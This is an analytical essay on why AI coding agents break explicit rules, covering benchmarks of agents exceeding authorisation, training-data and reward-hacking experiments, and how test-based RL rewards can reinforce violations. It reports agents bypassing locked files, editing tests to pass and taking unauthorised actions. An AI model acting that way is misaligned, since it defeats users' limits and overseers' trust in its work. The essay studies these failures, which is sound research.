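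SNARE does not separately report how often agents break explicit prohibitions, although 24 of its 120 combinations contain one. It does list 26 scenarios that produced a failure in at least 80% of the pairings that ran them, and seven of these contain an explicit prohibition. One of the seven, which involves skipping an unreliable test, produced a failure in all 19 pairings that ran it.

These failures don't establish that every agent defied the prohibition, because the detector may flag the extra work every time, whether the user allowed or prohibited it. Six of the 26 scenarios gave explicit permission, and one of those, about making unrelated changes, also produced a failure in all 19 of its pairings.

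### The 19.2% figure

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same overall rate, 19.2%. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, built the benchmark AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority.

For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would go beyond what the user had authorised. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agent took at least one of the actions listed as unauthorised for that task.

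The limits in these tasks were not explicit. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. Most people would probably agree that this is overstepping, but the designers deliberately showed the agent no text that named the unauthorised action or warned against it. A few kinds of task do give the agent some indication of the boundary, for example by burying a relevant detail in a large collection of material.

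The closest comparison is therefore with the locked file before Lim and Neo added their rule, when the rates were 87% to 94%. One likely reason for the large difference is that an agent in AuthorizationBench can always finish the task without overstepping. With the locked file, an agent could avoid overstepping only by leaving the requested change undone.

Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they did not (19.7%, calculated from the published counts), so overstepping did not obviously help them finish. These rates don't support the idea that agents overstep only when it helps them complete the task, although a habit learned where overstepping helped could persist where it doesn't.

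More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with average rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Average rates also differed little between the three harnesses, ranging from 18.1% to 19.7%. SNARE's harness averages ranged more widely, from 11.2% to 36.2%, but it used different tasks, models and detection rules.

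A simulated user was available throughout and would refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may help, but the agents chose when to ask, so the difference could reflect the kinds of run in which they asked. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

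The measurement seems reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 verdicts about overstepping. But only 32 of the 286 tasks involve software development. The others cover areas such as travel, healthcare and shopping, so the 19.2% rate is not specific to coding agents. Across all areas, 118 tasks include malicious text meant to make the agent overstep. In matched comparisons, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when exposed to malicious text (17.6%).

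### Percentages of what?

The similarity between 19.51% and 19.2% is a coincidence, because the two studies count different events in different kinds of run. The other figures for rule-breaking are at least as hard to compare.

| Study | What the percentage is out of | What counts | Was the limit stated? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Neo, locked file | 100 continued sessions per model | Any attempt to get past the lock | No | 87–94% |
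| Lim and Neo, with CLAUDE.md rule | The same 100 sessions per model | Any attempt to get past the lock | Yes | 0%, 0% and 13% |
| Qu and colleagues, SNARE | 10,000 runs of scenarios designed to tempt the agent | A forbidden act, or an unrequested file addition or deletion | In some scenarios | 19.51% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6,864 runs of tasks based on known cases of overstepping | At least one action from a list | No | 19.2% |
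| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes that developers objected to or corrected | A broken constraint | Usually | 38.33% |

Every task Zhang and colleagues used contained a reason for the agent to exceed its authority. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect this to happen in one of them therefore applies only to tasks of that kind. As an invented example, if one ordinary task in 20 contained such a reason and agents exceeded their authority in a fifth of those, they would do so in one ordinary task in 100.

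The rate also depends on whether it covers a single run or repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration, and at least one of the three runs overstepped in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration. For a developer who gives an agent similar work every day, a rate over repeated runs is more useful than the rate for a single run.

Someone deciding whether to rely on "do not edit tests/" needs to know how often an agent breaks that rule when the rule is in its prompt and it has a reason to break it. Among these studies, only the 300 runs with the CLAUDE.md rule come close to measuring that, and they all test the same rule.

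## Does public code teach agents to treat rules as optional?

Kimi K3 sometimes tried to get past a locked file despite a written rule against it. According to the training-data explanation, it learned this from public code, where developers often work around obstacles.

An undated opinion piece on C# Corner, a website for software developers, argues that noisy public code gives agents bad habits. According to the piece, agents plan from tutorial examples and ignore operational limits, approve their own changes after passing toy tests they wrote, and choose convenient but insecure settings because these are so common in public code.

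A stronger version of this argument also considers what public code leaves out. Developers sometimes disable a failing test or check, and the project's history records the change like any other, often without showing whether they had permission. A model trained on thousands of such changes learns the workaround but not the conditions that made it acceptable. When an agent later meets the same obstacle, one line in a rule file has to outweigh a very familiar pattern.

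In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects, agents sometimes modified protected templates despite explicit restrictions and occasionally wrote "using namespace std" where the coding standard prohibited it. Many C++ tutorials include that line, so a model that imitates public code would be likely to write it. *ProjDevBench* concludes that agents treat requirements as secondary to working code. Imitating public code could produce that priority, but so could training that rewards working code.

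For the data explanation to work, three things have to be true:

- Public repositories contain many habits that bend rules, such as skipping tests, suppressing warnings and bypassing checks on commits.
- Models acquire those habits from them.
- The habits survive post-training and are strong enough to override an explicit rule.

Each of these needs its own evidence. A count of disabled tests, for example, can't show what a model learned from them.

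### What a model can learn from a commit

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gives it, given all earlier tokens. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows a given context in the training text, regardless of whether that continuation was allowed.

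Take the failing refund test from the online shop, with some invented numbers. Suppose that in 90% of similar cases the developer was free to edit the test and did so 30% of the time. In the other 10%, a rule prohibited the edit and developers made it only 2% of the time. The overall frequency of edits is then

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272

If the training text shows only the failing test and the change, the model's best prediction is an edit 27.2% of the time, whether or not a rule prohibited it. If the text also shows the rule, the model can reduce its loss by learning to predict an edit only 2% of the time when the rule is present. So even developers who almost always follow their rules could teach a model to edit tests too freely if the text left those rules out.

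A git commit records the changed lines, an author, a date and usually a short message. The request for the change may be in an issue tracker, the limits in a contribution guide, and the permission in a conversation between two colleagues. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people learn a project's norms through review, while agents often start a task without that history. Some reviews are public, so a training set could include them with the code. The makers of the leading commercial models don't publish enough about their training text for outsiders to know how often a rule appears next to the work it governed.

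Public history also leaves out some rule-breaking changes, because maintainers reject them before they reach the main branch. Somebody probably accepted most of the test edits a model sees there, so the model would be learning to edit failing tests, which is a narrower lesson than learning that rules are optional. That habit could still lead an agent to break a rule like "do not edit tests/", but it would not explain why an agent ignores a rule against something developers rarely do.

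### How often do developers work around checks?

Kim, Yang and colleagues, in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, searched about 122,000 commits from 15 open-source Java systems for changes that disabled a test. Developers did this by commenting the test out, removing the marker that identifies it as a test, or adding a marker that tells the testing software to skip it. The researchers found 3,111 such changes, about one for every 39 commits. These changes were 19% more common than ordinary tidying of tests, such as renaming them.

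Developers never re-enabled 41% of the disabled tests, and most stayed disabled for several years. Kim and colleagues then read the history of 349 of them to find out why. Most had been failing. Many stayed off after someone had fixed the bug, and in some cases the team had decided not to fix the bug.

This is the closest match to the shop agent's edit. But these developers were mostly working on their own projects and probably had the right to switch a test off, so the count doesn't measure rule-breaking. A skipped test also usually leaves a visible marker in the code, whereas the shop agent changed the expected value and left a test that appeared to work.

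Suppressed warnings are common too, at least in some projects. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, a program that checks code for likely mistakes and poor style. It found 7,357 comments telling Pylint to ignore a particular warning, and about one in six code files had at least one. In most projects these comments accumulate over time.

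Many of the suppressions seem reasonable. Developers often added them because the warning was wrong or misleading, or because the project had its own naming conventions, and a developer who silences a false alarm isn't bending a rule. In the ten projects studied most closely, about half (50.8%) of the suppressions no longer suppressed anything. These comments can still do harm, because some also hid warnings that arose later.

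Other projects rarely use the feature. *Quieting the Static* (2023) looked at 1,425 repositories that use FindBugs or SpotBugs, which are similar programs for Java. Only 168 had a configuration file that suppressed at least one warning. The two studies count different things, so their figures don't conflict. Together they show that the amount of suppression in a model's training text depends on which languages and tools that text covers.

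Bypassed commit checks are harder to count. Many projects run a script, called a hook, before accepting a commit, and a developer can skip it with "git commit --no-verify". Git doesn't record the use of this option, so researchers can't count the bypasses from the commits. A model would have to learn to bypass checks from shell scripts, manuals and forum answers instead.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells the agent never to skip hooks unless the user explicitly requests it. The prompt shows that the harness designers saw a risk of agents skipping hooks, but it doesn't show that public code caused that risk.

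Continuous integration, which builds and tests a project automatically after each change, has an official way to skip checks. *Studying the Role of Reusing Crowdsourcing Knowledge in Software Development* (2025) describes this feature in Travis CI and finds that developers often don't use it. Skipping can be sensible when a commit changes only the documentation. A model trained on many skipped runs would learn little about breaking rules unless the text explained why developers skipped them.

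Many public projects have no tests. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17.17% of the open-source projects it covered, with 8.4% among very small projects and 67.2% among large ones. These figures are old, and model makers can favour better projects when they choose training data. A project without tests also has no rule about tests to break, so it might teach a model that work can be finished without testing, but not that the model may rewrite a test it was told to leave alone.

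Workarounds are therefore common enough in public code for a model to learn them. These counts don't show that the developers were breaking their projects' rules, because none of the studies checked what the rules were.

### Public repositories also contain discipline

By contrast, Willison (2026), a developer who writes about coding agents, finds that agents write decent Python tests partly because their training data contains so many good examples for pytest, a popular testing tool. The bad habit he sees most often in their tests is duplicated setup code, which is untidy but isn't cheating. This is one person's experience, but anyone who blames careless public code also has to explain why careful code didn't have as much influence.

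Willison also quotes the strict rules in the AGENTS.md file of SQLite, a widely used database. The project does not accept code written by agents, or pull requests without prior agreement and/or paperwork that places them in the public domain. A model trained on rules like these learns that they exist, but it learns to obey them only if the text also shows people obeying them.

Less of that text exists for rule files than for older contribution guides. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* cites estimates that 5% of mature repositories and 21.7% of repositories already using agents have adopted such files. The files are recent, and agents did much of the work under them.

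An agent can also break a project's norms because it lacks information about them. Voria and colleagues cite evidence that agents' pull requests still need substantial human revision because they don't follow project-specific conventions. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that gathers written and unwritten norms from a repository, checks them against the code and, when needed, the git history, and gives them to an existing agent.

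In a test of 121 tasks, all three models scored higher on norm compliance with this material than with more general documentation. He and colleagues didn't retrain the models, so the improvement must have come from the information. Some of what looks like disrespect for a project's norms is therefore ignorance of them. Supplying this information doesn't help with a rule already in the prompt, such as the one Kimi K3 broke.

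Patch size offers another possible test. Many public projects ask contributors for small, focused patches, and models have presumably seen many such patches in training. If agents only imitated public code, their patches should be about as large as human patches for the same work. Consistently larger patches would suggest another influence, such as rewards for completing tasks or instructions from the harness.

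Comparing averages for agents and people could mislead, because they may work on different tasks in different projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests take to resolve lies between repositories. Across the same set of repositories, this between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. The study measured time to resolve rather than patch size, but its results are a reason to compare agents and people within one repository, preferably on the same kind of task.

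### Do models copy the quality of the code around them?

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code (not the much later Codex CLI). Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not close the gap, which grew with the size of the model.

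The training objective explains this quite well. A file that already contains bugs is more likely to contain others, so a model trained to predict the rest of the file should add some. But Codex did not have the extensive post-training that coding agents have now, so its behaviour is better evidence of what pretraining teaches than of what current agents do.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on four current models, two Claude and two GPT. They built a small web application and asked the agents to add a feature that could be implemented in two equally valid ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. They tested six such pairs of options.

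The researchers first removed all existing examples from the application so that the agents had nothing relevant to copy. All four models preferred the same option in each pair. They must have learned these preferences in training. Their agreement could come from public code, since models from different companies probably train on much of the same code, or from similar post-training.

Zhu and colleagues then put back the examples, all written with the option the models did not prefer. The agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 runs. When only three files used that option, the agents copied it in 96% of runs if those files dealt with the same kind of data as the new feature, but in 4% if they dealt with another kind.

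The prompt had asked the agents to follow the existing conventions, so agents that copied them were also following instructions. The experiment still shows that agents easily give up at least some learned preferences, though these ones seem minor. A preference for finishing a task by changing an awkward test might be harder to give up.

Agents can also adopt bad practices by copying the code in the project they are working on. If half the project's tests are disabled, an agent that reads them may disable others, even if its training data contained nothing similar.

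### Does a written rule override the habit?

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents nearly always followed a written rule even when the existing code contradicted it. The researchers tested two agents on two pairs of coding options, and all the existing code used the option they didn't want. Without guidance, none of 60 runs produced working code with the option they wanted. An example in the prompt raised the number to 38, and a written rule that took priority over the existing code raised it to 59. In four open-source repositories, putting the rule in the instruction file raised the successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

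Rules can override existing code even when nothing says which takes priority. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) created 40 Python projects whose instruction files disagreed with their code. For example, a file might ask for "print" messages when every module used a logging tool. They reversed each conflict in some of the projects, so a general preference for one convention could not decide the result.

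Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. Across 160 runs, 90.1% of their choices followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing modules to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of those.

In those 20 runs, the agent went beyond the requested feature because it gave the written rule too much weight, so loose habits in public code are an unlikely cause of this kind of overreach.

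Xu and Wu attribute the result to later training that teaches models to rank instructions above the output of tools. This ranking protects agents from malicious text in web pages and files. An instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the project's code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Consistent with this explanation, the share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4% when the user's own instruction file included one added sentence giving the code priority. The experiment did not vary training, so it can't establish where the ranking came from.

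Both experiments are evidence against the idea that learned habits routinely override a clear rule. Still, using "print" instead of a logging tool barely interferes with the agent's task, whereas obeying "do not edit tests/" may mean leaving a test failing. The agents also did the work in single, fairly short runs.

Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about configuration and about money. It might have followed a learned view of good practice instead. If that view led it to handle money more carefully, this would not be a permissive habit.

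### What happens when researchers change the training text?

Experiments that change a model's training text give better evidence about cause. Hu, Wright and colleagues ran one at Anthropic and reported what they called preliminary results in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often games its rewards and another about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed gaming rewards but did not demonstrate it.

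The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other. Without this training, a small Claude model called Haiku gamed the request in 4.1% of its responses to file-based tasks. The rate rose to 7.2% after training on documents about a Claude that cheats, and fell to 2.9% after training on the opposite set. For the largest model in another group, the rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the cheating documents and fell to 3.5% with the opposite set. The second-largest model in that group did not game its tasks more often after training on the documents about cheating, and the researchers do not know why.

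One of the tests measured something quite close to test tampering. Haiku received Python puzzles along with the grading code, which had a weakness that let an answer replace the test. Comments in the code pointed this out. After training on documents about cheating and a brief stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku tried to replace the test in 0.09% of cases. The comparison model, which was not trained on the documents, tried in 0.02%.

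After more realistic post-training, attempts to replace tests fell to zero or nearly zero, which removed the difference between the models. Some smaller effects on other kinds of gaming remained. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models further on helpful conversations, after which they showed very little focus on rewards. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating. Models previously trained on documents about a Claude that cheats became much more likely than the other models to reason about maximising their reward. A habit learned from earlier text can therefore be hard to detect and still affect what a model learns in later training.

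These documents were very different from ordinary repositories. They described Claude by name, and the models were trained on them repeatedly (about 150 million tokens in the set about cheating). The experiment also had no project rule against replacing the test. It shows that training on text about a behaviour can change that behaviour in a model, but not how much scattered disabled tests in public code would matter.

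In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying the material about AI throughout pretraining. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

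The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. They wrote the artificial documents to match one set of scenarios, based on articles, and kept another set, based on textbooks, out of the documents. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
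|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good examples changed the results on the textbook scenarios. All four models then went through the same post-training, which used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

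So an effect of pretraining can survive post-training. However, after post-training, the model that had read extra examples of bad behaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier for later training to correct. If careless code worked the same way, adding it to pretraining could make the final agent more careful. That is a guess, since the experiment used descriptions of AI and multiple-choice answers, the models didn't edit any code, and the post-training included no rewards for passing tests.

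*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer in subject matter. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Training on the same kind of code no longer had this effect when the requests were changed so that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

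In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the stated purpose of the code changed what the model learned from it. If public commits leave out the reason for disabling a test, a model may similarly learn the wrong lesson from a legitimate change. But the researchers fine-tuned the model on a concentrated set of bad examples, and their main result concerned its general conduct, not its obedience to project rules.

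*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), from Anthropic, found something similar when models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. A one-line change to the system prompt during training, presenting the cheating as acceptable, reduced later misalignment by 75–90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that pretraining had taught the models to associate cheating with bad behaviour. If this is right, the training text did not present cheating as a normal, acceptable way to work, though a model could still learn to cheat despite that association.

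### Some learned preferences make agents stricter

If agents mainly learned carelessness from public code, they should be most likely to break rules that ask for extra care. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They gave agents an AGENTS.md file with a rule that favoured one value over another, then asked for 12 changes to a small codebase in random order.

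In one version, the rule told the agent to write passwords for service accounts directly into the source code, which is convenient for testing but insecure. The reverse version prohibited this. Two other pairs of rules set privacy against the usefulness of data and security against speed. The researchers ran each version with and without comments in the code that argued against the rule. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about a legal investigation.

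GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke the rule to include passwords when the comments warned that it was insecure. They rarely broke the rule against including passwords, even when the comments encouraged including them. GPT-5 mini showed the same asymmetry when security conflicted with speed. When the comments favoured security, it followed the insecure rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request.

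Putting passwords in source code is a well-known bad habit among developers, so models that simply favored common shortcuts would have done the opposite. These models seem to have learned a preference for security that can override an instruction. That preference could plausibly have come from safety training after pretraining, or from the many warnings about exposed passwords in public code and discussions.

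Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, broke a rule that protected users' privacy when comments said that keeping personal details would make the data more useful. Saebo and colleagues suggest that it may have had weaker safety training, but they didn't test this. Models evidently learn different preferences, and some of these are permissive.

The agents that chose security still broke an explicit rule, so the results don't show that they respect rules in general. Some of the comments also looked like newer orders from the company's lawyers, and an agent could reasonably have taken those as a correction to AGENTS.md. Saebo and colleagues used only ten runs per condition, small codebases and rather artificial rules. A program scored most of the results by searching the code for particular text, so it could count a mistake as a violation. A second check, in which a language model counted only deliberate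 violations, supported the main asymmetries but not the violations recorded when no comments opposed the convenience rule.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained matched models with and without rule-bending code and then checked whether they obeyed project rules. Tice and colleagues' design could be adapted to do this. One model would learn from ordinary code. For a second, researchers would replace as many disabled tests, suppressed warnings and instructions for bypassing checks as possible with otherwise similar code, keeping the total amount the same. A third would learn from code containing more of these examples than usual.

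A fourth model would be trained on the extra workarounds along with the original request, the project's rules and any permission the developer had received. If it broke fewer rules than the third, that would support the idea that models misread commits because the permission is missing. Comparing only the first two models couldn't provide that evidence.

The researchers should give all four models the same post-training and test them before and after it. They should also train copies of each model with and without rewards for passing tests. Hu, Wright and colleagues' results suggest that an apparently harmless difference caused by earlier training text could reappear when reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Without these copies, the researchers couldn't tell whether the code caused the violations on its own or only in combination with the rewards.

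The test tasks would put a clear rule in the prompt, such as "do not edit tests/", and give the agent an easy way to break it. The agent should be able to finish some tasks without breaking the rule, while in others it should stop and report a conflict. The researchers should also include rules against things developers rarely do. If the models trained on workarounds broke only the rule about tests more often, they would have learned a particular habit. If they also broke the other rules more often, they might have learned to treat rules in general as optional.

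Removing code could also make a model worse at programming. It might then break fewer rules because it didn't think of a workaround, or more because it couldn't fix the real bug. The researchers would therefore have to measure programming ability separately and make sure the models could do the tasks.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The researchers got most of the benefit of good examples by changing only the final 10% of base-model training, which suggests a cheaper version of the experiment. Models of this size might struggle with long coding tasks, so the experiment would need larger models or shorter tasks.

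They would also need more runs than most current studies have. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 13% of runs, as Kimi K3 did, and removing workarounds from its training text reduces this to 8%. A comparison would need about 590 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two models trained on the same text can also differ slightly by chance, so it would be better to train several copies of each.

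## How can a reward for passing tests teach an agent to break rules?

Reinforcement learning can make rule-breaking more common even if nobody intends to reward it. It does so when the agent occasionally breaks a rule during training and passes its tests more often as a result. The first violations could come from habits learned from public code, such as disabling a failing test, and the rewards could then make them routine.

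### One update on one task

In RLVR on code, a training task consists of a repository, a request and a set of tests. The model attempts the task several times, each in a fresh copy of the repository. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. After each attempt, a program runs the tests and typically gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

A common way to compare attempts is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts as

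A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. An attempt that beats the group average has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in it. A negative advantage lowers them. The procedure limits how far one update can move the model, so a habit builds up over many updates. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, for example, ran 1,600 updates, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, or about 819,000 attempts in total.

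*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with others at the same task. It includes no outside standard of good conduct. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a forbidden edit gets as much credit as the correct bug fix beside it.

In the online shop example, now with invented numbers, the model makes eight attempts at the failing refund test, and the prompt includes "do not edit tests/". Four attempts obey the rule, and one of those passes. The other four edit the test, and three of them pass. Half of all attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failure has −1.

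| Attempts | Passes | Failures | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rule | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Broke the rule | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The reward program checked only the test results, but the update still makes violations more likely overall. Three of the attempts that passed broke the rule and only one followed it, so the update reinforces breaking the rule more than following it.

The exact sums depend on the version of the formula, but their direction is the same in each. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of standard deviation affects the estimate. With the other common choice, the sums here would be about −1.87 and +1.87. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the sums would be −1 and +1.

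A lone success on a hard task can have a particularly strong effect. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) considers pass-or-fail rewards, for which a passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), where q is the fraction of attempts that pass. If one of eight attempts passes, and does so by editing the test, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each failure.

The tests push the model towards violations only on tasks where breaking the rule improves its chances of passing. If obedient attempts also passed three times out of four, both sums would be zero. If all eight attempts passed, or all eight failed, every advantage would be zero.

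The model also has to try the violation before training can reinforce it. If it starts out breaking a rule in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a violation. At a starting rate of 30%, almost every group will contain one.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose the developers add a check that detects a violation with probability d and subtracts a penalty λ from the reward. Using the same invented pass rates, the expected rewards are

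obeying: 0.25

violating: 0.75 − dλ

Obeying has the higher expected reward only if dλ is greater than 0.5. If the check catches every violation, a penalty just over 0.5 is enough. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5, five times the reward for passing. More generally, dλ has to exceed the difference between the two pass rates.

With perfect detection and a penalty of 1, the sums in the table reverse to +2 for the obedient attempts and −2 for the violating ones. Developers can therefore correct the incentive without making obedient attempts pass more often.

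False alarms raise the penalty needed. If the check wrongly penalises an obedient attempt with probability f, the condition becomes (d − f)λ > 0.5. A check that catches 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of obedient attempts would need a penalty above 10. With a penalty that large, the model might learn to avoid anything that resembles a violation, including edits that users want.

Developers could instead give no reward to an attempt with a detected violation. The expected reward for violating would then be 0.75(1 − d), assuming that detection doesn't depend on whether the attempt passes. That is below 0.25 only if the check catches more than two-thirds of violations. Developers wouldn't have to choose a penalty, but they also couldn't increase it to make up for weak detection.

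The agent still gets the full reward for violations that the check can't detect. If the check covers only tests/, the agent might therefore learn to add a special case for 5.01 to the program instead of editing the test.

### Why tasks without rules can't teach obedience

The worked example had a rule in the prompt, but Wei and colleagues trained their model on prompts containing a bug description and the relevant code, with no project rule file. Two models could behave identically on such prompts but differ when a prompt contains "do not edit tests/", with one obeying the rule and the other ignoring it. Both would produce the same attempts during training and receive the same rewards, so the rewards would not favor the obedient model.

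This kind of training can still change how a model treats rules, because the same parameters produce its behaviour whether or not a task includes rules. But any improvement in following rules would be a side effect. Adding AGENTS.md files to the tasks wouldn't be enough to reward the agent for following them, since the reward would also have to depend on whether it did.

SWE-RL's reward did depend on one instruction, the format for the model's edits. A response in the wrong format scored −1. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues started from used the correct format in 12.2% of its test responses before training and 95.6% afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples worked about as well, at 96.2%. A format is easier to check than most project rules, but the result suggests that models can quickly learn to follow an instruction when breaking it lowers their reward.

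In an earlier version of the project, each prompt showed the model only the files that a human developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was shown. Wei and colleagues then added related files that the developer had left alone. They don't report how often the model made unnecessary edits before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, this is a fairly direct example of training tasks teaching a model to edit too much without anyone deliberately rewarding the extra edits.

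### What can "reward shaping" be blamed for?

People sometimes use "reward shaping" to mean almost any decision about how to score a model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, uses the term for an adjustment to a score that measures how closely a model's patch resembles a human-written one. In this loose sense, the claim that reward shaping causes rule-breaking means little more than that the reward causes it.

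In the strict sense, shaping means adding extra rewards to a task to help the model learn it faster, but this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theory, gives the example of a bicycle that earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The designer then adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. The bicycle can now do better by riding in circles and collecting the bonus repeatedly. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

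Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid it. They give each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential, and restrict the extra reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. They proved that a policy, or way of choosing actions, is optimal with F added if and only if it is optimal without F.

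The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1 and the potential is zero once an attempt ends. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … + (0 − Φ(s_n)) = −Φ(s_0)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. By the time a bicycle completes a circle, it has lost whatever it gained. All attempts at the same coding task start in the same state, so their rewards change by the same amount and their advantages don't change. In the worked example, the sums would still be −2 and +2.

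For a coding agent, a shaping reward of this kind could give partial credit whenever another test starts to pass, take it back if the test fails again, and remove any remaining credit at the end. The agent would get earlier feedback, but it would gain exactly as much reward from breaking the rule as before.

The theorem therefore limits what shaping can explain. If breaking a rule is the best policy under a reward with strict, potential-based shaping, it was already the best policy under the original reward. The designers should look for the problem in the original reward, which may, for example, come from tests that don't check the rule. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that is neither potential-based nor a rescaling of the original reward can change the best policy in some environments. One example is a bonus for every file the agent edits, which it could collect by making pointless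 edits, much as the bicycle went in circles.

The theorem compares policies but doesn't predict which one a model will reach by the end of a limited training run, so shaping may still affect which habits the model picks up. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), models learned to improve their own patches over several rounds in a training stage that used potential-based rewards, and couldn't do so without that stage.

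### How different rewards treat an unrequested edit

Suppose the shop agent fixes the rounding error and also, without being asked, reorganises a nearby module, which still works. Whether the extra work lowers the agent's reward depends on how the developers calculate it.

| Reward | Effect of the extra edit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | None, if the tests still pass | Any change that the tests don't cover |
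| Similarity to a human patch | Lowers the score | Good solutions that look different |
| Rubric or model judge | Depends on the criteria and what the judge sees | Anything the criteria leave out |
| User feedback | Lowers the score if the user objects | Edits that the user doesn't notice |

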